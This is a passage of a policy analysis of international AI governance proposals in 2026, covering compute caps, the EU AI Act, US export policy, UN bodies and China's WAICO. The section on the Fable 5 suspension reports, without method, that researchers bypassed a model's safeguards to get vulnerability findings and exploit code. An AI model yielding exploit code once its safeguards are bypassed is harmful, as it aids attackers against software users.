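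The nuclear system offers a useful lesson about incentives. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. The September call has the beginnings of a similar bargain. Its signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, but they have not said who would pay for it.

### Certifying governments, as in civil aviation

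*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of inspecting individual companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI, and auditors would check whether each government had the laws and regulators to apply them. National regulators would still license and supervise the companies.

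Members would enforce the standards through trade. They could ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop selling specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification, so that any member that kept trading freely with uncertified jurisdictions would risk losing its own certification.

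Their main precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It has little power to punish anyone, but its member states can. The US Federal Aviation Administration lowered Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in September 2023. Because the penalty fell on the airlines, they had a reason to want a better regulator at home.

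This avoids some of the inspectorate's problems, because foreign officials need less access to a company's secrets and a group of large markets can start without a Security Council vote. But AI is harder to control at a border than aircraft, which have to land where the authorities can see them. A user can reach an AI service over the internet or download an open-weight model, and customs officers have no obvious way to tell whether a chatbot helped to design an imported car. Aviation standards also draw on decades of crash investigations, while AI testers still disagree about what to measure.

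The larger difficulty is that the countries enforcing certification might depend on the country they have to punish. Mexico's airlines needed the American market, whereas an AI organisation without the United States might have to punish the country that supplies most of the world's AI computing power, and its members would lose access to the best models. Certification therefore looks better suited to extending an agreement between the leading countries than to creating one.

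### A treaty that caps training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous advances in AI until people know how to proceed safely. Existing applications could continue. The draft agreement was written by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

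The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring. To enforce these limits, governments would locate AI chips and bring any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴, so developers could run small projects on unmonitored clusters but would be very slow to exceed the cap in secret.

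Earlier arms-control treaties also used numerical limits. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons. With such limits, negotiators don't have to agree on how dangerous each weapon or model is. But a fixed cap on computing power, unlike one on explosive yield, allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, developers could match a model that now takes 10²⁵ operations under a cap of 10²⁴ in just over two years.

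The MIRI team therefore adds a ban on research that would advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This closes part of the gap, but governments would have to monitor researchers and suppress certain findings, including some with ordinary commercial or scientific uses. The team acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The case for accepting these serious drawbacks depends on two claims, that superintelligence could arrive soon and that testing and safeguards would not control it. Someone who rejects either claim has good reason to prefer an inspectorate.

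### Binding rules in Europe

Europe has already produced a treaty and a law, though neither is the global regime that these proposals envisage. The treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union, but countries elsewhere can join the treaty. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. Signatories must ratify the treaty before its duties bind them, and it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

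Countries that ratify the treaty must ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate, and consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban. Governments can apply the treaty's provisions directly to private companies or meet its aims through other measures. They report to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines.

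The treaty has wide exemptions. It leaves out national defence and does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This research exemption covers the period when a frontier developer first discovers what its model can do. The 2026 hacking incidents happened during testing, and governments could disagree about whether the exception for harmful tests applied.

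The EU's AI Act is narrower in territory but much more specific. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

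The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, arrange its own evaluation and ultimately order a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models.

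These rules already cover much of what the September call's signatories want from companies. An American or Chinese developer that wants European customers has to obey them even if its government signs nothing. They are still only a partial substitute for a treaty. A developer can keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some versions of Llama, or use it only inside the company, and a dangerous model could still harm Europeans in either case. The Act also leaves most testing to the developer, whereas the September signatories want independent evaluators.

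### Can a treaty keep up?

The slow progress of talks on autonomous weapons suggests that an AI treaty may also take years. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, countries agreed to spend another two years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes the Brazilian ambassador as saying, "Diplomats are very slow." The AI Act took over three years from proposal to entry into force, and legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models during that time because the Commission's original 2021 draft had none.

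Supporters of a framework convention reply that governments could agree now on general duties and an institution, then set the thresholds when testers know more. Balakrishnan suggests starting with shared science, comparable tests and rapid reporting of incidents, which countries could pursue even while they disagree about regulation. The AI Act shows how part of this could work, because the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law.

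The best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every party without new ratification. The climate convention shows how the same approach can disappoint. Countries adopted it in 1992, but the first binding emissions targets did not take effect until 2005.

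The autonomous weapons talks are harder for supporters to explain, because they also take place under a framework treaty. That treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has general provisions and separate protocols for particular weapons. It has been in force since 1983, and 128 countries have ratified it. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. An early framework saves time only if its members can later adopt thresholds over the objections of a few.

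A worldwide convention with such a rule would be difficult to negotiate. A UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, which opposes global governance of AI altogether, objected to the draft. So did the EU, although the Commission's president had signed the September call. China is more open to a UN framework, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that he wanted a "consensus-based" one, The Irish Times reports. If he meant that every state must agree, any large AI power could veto the thresholds that apply to its own developers.

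## The case for national leadership and voluntary coalitions

The United States opposes having any international AI regulator. On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, as quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated the phrase at the Security Council the next day. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he told other governments that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Both men spoke of "super intelligence", the name Trump now wants for AI in general.

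The administration believes that to keep the country safe, American companies should build the best AI, American law should deal with misuse, and friendly countries should use American technology instead of China's.

### Why supporters reject a global regulator

Rules meant to prevent a rare disaster can delay ordinary benefits, such as better diagnosis or cheaper software. Vice President JD Vance made this case in Paris in February 2025, when he said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He also suspected that dominant companies were asking for safety rules that would protect them from competitors. A year later, Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*.

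The suspicion of large companies is reasonable, but the argument about delay is strongest for harms that people can repair. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Trump criticised warnings that AI could "kill us all" and said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. Prosecutors mostly act after a crime, which is too late to prevent the irreversible accidents that worry supporters of a treaty.

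A global body would also give rivals a say over American technology. *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's July 2025 strategy, says Chinese companies have influenced international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it makes countering Chinese influence in international bodies a priority. This concern grows with the body's powers and is greatest for a treaty whose members could tighten the rules by a vote, because the United States might be outvoted.

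American officials say less about cheating, but their distrust of China supports the objection that it might secretly break a treaty. A country that keeps a treaty while its rival breaks it is as badly placed as a developer that tests while its rival launches. This objection would lose much of its force if inspectors could detect violations.

Kratsios would leave regulation to each country's representatives. This suits the United States, which has authority over most of the leading developers, better than it suits governments that have authority over none.

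Trump's main argument at the UN was that whoever wins at AI wins overall. A lead can help with safety, since a developer that is a year ahead can spend three months on testing without falling behind. But the leader has to be willing to use its lead this way, and Trump promised to encourage the industry, "not rein it in".

### What the United States is building instead

The American AI export programme began with an executive order of July 2025 (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). Under it, groups of companies offer packages that cover the whole AI "stack", from chips and data centres to models and applications, and the government promotes these packages abroad. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) presented them to Asia-Pacific governments as a tool of bilateral diplomacy.

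The idea draws heavily on what happened with mobile networks. Many countries bought 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and found it too cumbersome to replace when they later learned of security concerns, according to Meridian International Center's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. The administration wants American AI to become the default in the same way.

The programme has since grown to include financing and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help governments use AI in public services. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* also describes a "national champions" initiative, which combines partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. This is partly an answer to countries that want to build everything themselves. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that full self-sufficiency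 is unrealistic and that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available. No country has to join. The order assigns tasks to American agencies, and a buyer is bound by whatever contract it signs.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a coalition to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten partners, including the EU and Germany, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The coalition's declaration is non-binding, but the State Department plans three funding agreements of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to trace and speed up shipments, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports.

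At the same summit, the United States and 34 other states signed a joint statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, asked governments to see AI first as an opportunity, not mainly as something to restrict. The statement expresses a shared preference for growth but does not legally oblige any of the 35 to change a law or buy a product. The Irish Times reports, however, that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, accused the organisers of Pax Silica of forming "exclusive small circles" and forcing countries to pick sides.

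The main domestic measure is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which appears in full in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
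2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Agencies had 60 days to set this up, but developers do not have to take part. The 30-day limit was a compromise, negotiated down from 90 days, according to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow or if officials need more time to find a problem. The definition is already narrow in that it considers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was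 poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

Developers made promises of their own in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described it as "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

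The administration still cooperates with other governments. It signed the New Delhi Declaration and agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials also took part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, though only at working level. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model before its launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The administration therefore objects to a body with authority over states, but it is willing to talk, share information and test models without one.

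### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Under this approach, other countries would rely on American AI. The strongest challenge to it is that in June 2026 the US government cut those countries off from two of the most capable American models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic to impose export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company would need a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and would face penalties for not complying. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic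 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios that the government had already tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defences.

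Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension kept little from an attacker. But Anthropic tested its own defence, and the government's letter gave no details of its concerns, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the danger justified the order.

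The controls lasted 18 days. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, so *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) slightly overstates the shutdown when it describes both models as unavailable worldwide for the whole period. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

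Ten days before the letter, Executive Order 14409 had stated that its provisions did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. The letter did not formally contradict this, because the order left agencies' existing legal powers untouched and the Commerce Department relied on export controls. Even so, a developer could cooperate fully with the voluntary process and still lose its foreign customers overnight. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

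### How partners responded

European officials mostly accepted that powerful models might need restrictions, but they objected to being treated like adversaries. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, challenged reporters to find a more trusted partner than Europe (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset". In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called the suspension a wake-up call and asked for more European digital autonomy.

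Governments also tried to get better terms from Washington. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that several members raised the trusted-partners scheme with Lutnick at the Évian summit. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Lutnick pitched it himself, so both sides seem to have wanted some arrangement. The United Arab Emirates wanted to help design the controls. Its assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that partners should apply similar standards together instead of having rules imposed on them.

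The EU's decision to join Pax Silica in late June, while the controls were still in force, is better evidence for the American approach than anything its supporters said. Although angry, the EU evidently still saw some value in the coalition, but signing a non-binding declaration committed it to little. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit if they did, but his description fits what the EU was doing.

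Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want the export programme to succeed. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, said the suspension showed that the strategy behind the programme no longer mattered to decision makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's disclosures that year about American surveillance. The Obama administration made substantial reforms, but distrust persisted, and the EU's highest court later struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

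Kerry also reports that some 46 countries are publicly funding about 135 sovereign AI projects. This shows how widely governments want alternatives, but many of the projects started before June, so the total is a poor measure of the suspension's effect. Purchasing decisions over the next few years would be a better measure. If governments that planned to buy American packages choose other suppliers, or pay extra for systems they can run without American permission, the cutoff will have done lasting damage to the export strategy.

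### Is this the price of leadership?

Defenders of the suspension can reply that a leading country has to make supply conditional on security. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. If the safeguards on such a model failed, partners would be among the victims, so they benefit from a government that can stop it. The Commerce Department acted three days after the release, which an international body would struggle to match. Partners had Fable 5 back within three weeks, and buying from China would also carry political risk.

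Many critics accept part of this. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. ARI, an American advocacy group, would also let officials block a model in extraordinary situations, but it says this decision did not follow a clear, rules-based process and warns against political favouritism. The worry about favouritism is understandable here, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic when the letter arrived.

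The reply justifies a power to stop a dangerous model, but it is a much weaker justification for a ban based on nationality. Amazon's technique would work equally well for an American and a Norwegian. American authorities can more easily prosecute a hacker who lives in the United States, which is some reason to treat users abroad differently, but little reason to exclude Anthropic's foreign staff in California or the cyber defenders of allied governments.

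The experience with Huawei also gives buyers a reason to hesitate. If AI infrastructure is as hard to replace as a 5G network, a government should find out before buying whether its supplier can cut it off. The trusted-partners scheme might reassure some governments, but CEPA warns that it would turn access into a privilege. Rasser wants the United States to develop options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. Notice periods and published criteria would help too, provided Washington could not drop them at will. Washington could give partners that assurance in a bilateral supply agreement, without a global regulator, but it would have to accept a binding limit on its freedom to act.

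## The case for universal participation and shared access

A supply agreement with Washington could reassure America's partners, but most countries would still have little say in how companies build AI or how governments control it. The United Nations, China and many developing countries want every state to take part in making the rules and to share in the technology. They think rules written only by the states that build AI lack legitimacy, because the results affect people everywhere. They also think a state without computing power, skills and data can't benefit much from AI or help govern it.

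### A seat at the table and the means to use it

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Supporters of this view often point to 118 countries, mostly developing ones, that take no part in the major discussions. The figure comes from a UN advisory body, which in 2024 compared seven non-UN initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration and the OECD's AI principles, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them and seven rich countries had joined all.

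The United Nations panel's report of July 2026 still gives the figure in the present tense, which was hard to justify by then. The New Delhi Declaration had attracted 86 states in February, and 163 countries sent delegations to a UN meeting on AI a few days after the report came out. Most governments now attend some of the international meetings on AI, though the other participants don't have to take their views into account.

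How much legitimacy matters also depends on the rule. If the United States makes American companies test their models, other countries gain some protection and lose little, so excluding them from the decision does them little injustice. If the leading states agreed to cap training everywhere, they would restrict countries that had never consented, and those countries would have a much stronger claim to a vote. Still, giving each state one vote is a crude way to represent people. Tuvalu has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, and many of the governments that vote there do not answer to their own citizens.

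The argument about capacity starts from the AI divide, the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and influence over how developers build AI. The UN panel distinguishes three kinds of national capacity: infrastructure, talent, and the government's ability to understand and regulate the technology. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with changes in AI.

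Access to AI can be dangerous without the capacity to check its output. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, and the UN panel describes machine translations into the language that turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A health ministry doesn't need its own frontier model to catch such errors, but it does need people who know both Tigrinya and medicine, a set of test sentences, enough computing power to run the tests, and the authority to keep a bad tool out of hospitals.

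"Capacity" covers things with very different prices, and supporters of shared access weaken their case when they don't distinguish between them. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. Divided among 118 countries, that would be about $25 million each, which could pay for a small testing institute and some university posts for several years, but only a fraction of the cost of a leading model. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) lists the fund's financing and operation among the questions that still need work.

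Some critics on the left doubt that more access is the right aim. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, object that UN discussions treat limited access to AI as a deficit to overcome, without asking who profits from its spread or whether it works in development projects. The UN panel partly answers them by distinguishing access from adoption and saying that access alone creates no economic value. Firms and public services also need skills, good data and changes in how they work. This answer can help a government make AI useful, but it leaves open whether the same money would do more good elsewhere, for example in hiring nurses.

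### A scientific panel for all governments

In September 2024, the advisory body that produced the figure of 118 proposed the UN's two new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a forum for governments. Governments endorsed them the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa chair it. Its job is to describe the evidence on civilian AI, including where scientists disagree, and it makes no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that the chairs decided against recommendations because these would politicise the evidence. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries, including Iran, Israel and Russia,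 have one each.

The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but America's European and Asian allies voted in favor. The margin was far wider than in the later committee vote on a draft about the UN's role in AI. Governments seem much readier to let the UN describe AI than to let it help govern AI, although disputes over the draft's wording could explain some of the difference.

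The panel's July report is preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. On governance capacity, it makes several points that matter to governments outside the leading states:

- Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from legislation to company codes, but they rarely measure real effects. Some only count inputs such as training programmes, which doesn't show whether a regulator can test a model.
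- The evidence comes mainly from rich, English-speaking places. Young American workers in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect. A labour ministry in Kenya can't safely plan from either result.

The panel also describes ways to build capacity, such as regional safety institutes, secondments for regulators, joint doctoral programmes, and computing credits for local developers. Some of these passages come close to recommendations. The panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous discussion between developers, governments and scientists, though as a UN body it has an interest in that conclusion.

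A week after the report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues published a critique in Tech Policy Press. They stated in the headline that the report does not establish the panel's independence. It is reasonable to ask whether the panel is independent. The General Assembly, a political body, appoints the members. One of them, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud, which sells AI services. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation.

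In the panel's defence, few people understand frontier AI without having worked with the companies that build it. The report also names its donors, and a single government would find it hard to steer 40 scientists from 37 countries, several of them rivals. This mix protects well against national bias, but less well against interests that many members might share, such as funding for AI research. Publishing reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, as the UN's climate panel does, would let outsiders see which objections the authors accepted or dismissed.

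### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. All 193 UN members could take part on equal terms. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the process, which Aneja and Gupta see as an effort to move attention away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings.

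The chairs had spent six months gathering views and received more than 1,500 written submissions, over half of them from Asia and Africa. Only governments ranked capacity-building as their top priority. Most of the other groups, which included companies and civil society, ranked safety first.

The difference is easy to exaggerate. A government that cannot test a model in its own languages lacks both capacity and safety, and would probably put the problem under whichever heading brought funding. Most UN members are also developing countries, so a count of governments gives their needs more weight than a count of AI companies or research groups would. Even so, the ranking suggests that supporters of a safety treaty may need to offer money, training or computing power to win over many of the governments whose votes they want.

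The chairs' summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports four areas of emerging agreement. The first is that AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity. The second is that persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment. The third is that governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout a system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Almost any government could accept all four, because they leave open who should pay and which products should change.

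Aneja and Gupta mainly object that the UN has no authority to turn these discussions into enforceable commitments. They think another forum is of limited use because researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms. They want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for frontier companies. They would also give regulators practical tools that don't depend on the companies' good faith, such as purchasing standards and incident-reporting procedures.

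Five civil-society coalitions found that participation was incomplete. Their joint *Civil Society Read Out Report* (Global Network Initiative, 2026) says that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that governments had few direct exchanges with other participants. It asks the organisers to help people from developing countries get visas. It also notes that the 2.2 billion people still offline are largely missing from AI training data. Developers increasingly train new models on the output of older ones, so this gap in the data could become harder to close even if everyone gets an internet connection.

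Defenders of the Dialogue can argue that a forum with real powers would never have drawn such wide attendance. The United States sent only an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, and it would have opposed a body that could bind it. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra. Several others thought the Geneva meeting had given developing countries their first real chance to influence the direction of AI governance.

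That is a fair defence of a first meeting, but the Dialogue has little time to show results. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel's runs for three years. The New York session coincides with a review of the Global Digital Compact. If the session produces money for the fund, a common format for incident reports or tests that small countries can use, the Dialogue will have achieved something without any power to command. If it produces only another statement of shared concerns, the critics will have the better argument.

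### China's action plans

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, has 13 points and supports both of the UN's new bodies. It calls for wider access to computing infrastructure, data and open-source software, along with common technical standards and help for developing countries. On safety, it favours risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats. Its proposals are for all countries and include no penalties or spending targets.

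Premier Li Qiang launched the plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, made a similar case to the Security Council in September 2026, criticising Pax Silica and asking for a consensus-based framework under the UN.

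The 2026 conference produced two further plans, the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and the International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The first covers eight areas, including computing power, open ecosystems and security. The conference's main diplomatic result, however, was the treaty that created WAICO.

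### Who has joined China's organisation

Reports give WAICO either 29 or 38 founding states, and both numbers were correct when published. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures at the end of the month. By November China was counting 38 founding members, so that is the current figure, although the named signatories total only 37.

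| Signed | Africa | Asia | Europe and the Americas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 (29) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia, Venezuela |
| 30–31 July 2026 (8) | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | Dominica, Georgia |

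The names in the first row come from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. This is an unusual source for a treaty's membership, but the list matches the regional totals in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, which counted 10 African and 12 Asian signatories. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that few African countries had joined, but the list contradicts them, since 13 of the 37 named states are African.

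WAICO's membership is still far from universal. It includes about a fifth of the UN's members, and The Business Times' *Waico* notes that none of the original 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU. India is not among the named signatories either. China says that others are welcome. It has invited the European Commission to join, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. Shortly before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, its ambassador in Washington publicly urged the United States to join, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports.

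The treaty seems to ask little of its members. The foreign ministry's summary describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the beneficial, safe and fair development of AI. It mentions no duty to test models, report incidents, share computing power or pay a set contribution. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, adds that the organisation will help members exchange technology, align national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. Members could use or ignore these services.

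China's legislature ratified the agreement in November. A foreign ministry spokesman said China was taking the lead in ratifying it and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building in developing countries (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*). Клерк.ру reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but that date may apply only to Russia, since the site gives the same date for the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement.

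### Does it serve China's exports?

Many Western observers think WAICO is for show, and some in Tanner and colleagues' discussion called it an exercise in optics without clear commitments. A more serious worry is that it will have practical effects that mainly benefit Chinese companies. An official who learns to run hospital software on a Chinese cloud service is likely to buy more of that service, and shared technical standards can favour products that already meet them. China's state planning agency used the 2026 conference to publish successful AI applications from more than 20 countries, which is useful information for health ministries and also good advertising. The Business Times thinks WAICO could influence how countries use AI even without formal authority.

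The risk is real, but help with an export motive can still be useful. The American export programme also has a commercial purpose. A government with offers from both countries can bargain for a lower price, local data storage or training for its engineers. Some members may not get an American offer. Iran's representative told WAICO's first summit that every country should have affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing power and models, and criticised technological restrictions and unilateral coercive measures, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

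WAICO has 38 members, and its budget and purchasing rules will be better evidence of its purpose than its founding speeches. It will look much more like an international organisation if it buys equipment from any supplier, publishes its contracts and lets members outvote the host, but like an export agency if nearly all the money goes to Chinese firms. Participants cited by Tanner and colleagues think China has so far delivered more of its help through open-weight models than through diplomatic commitments. Countries can download these models without joining any organisation.

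### A shared project for mid-sized economies

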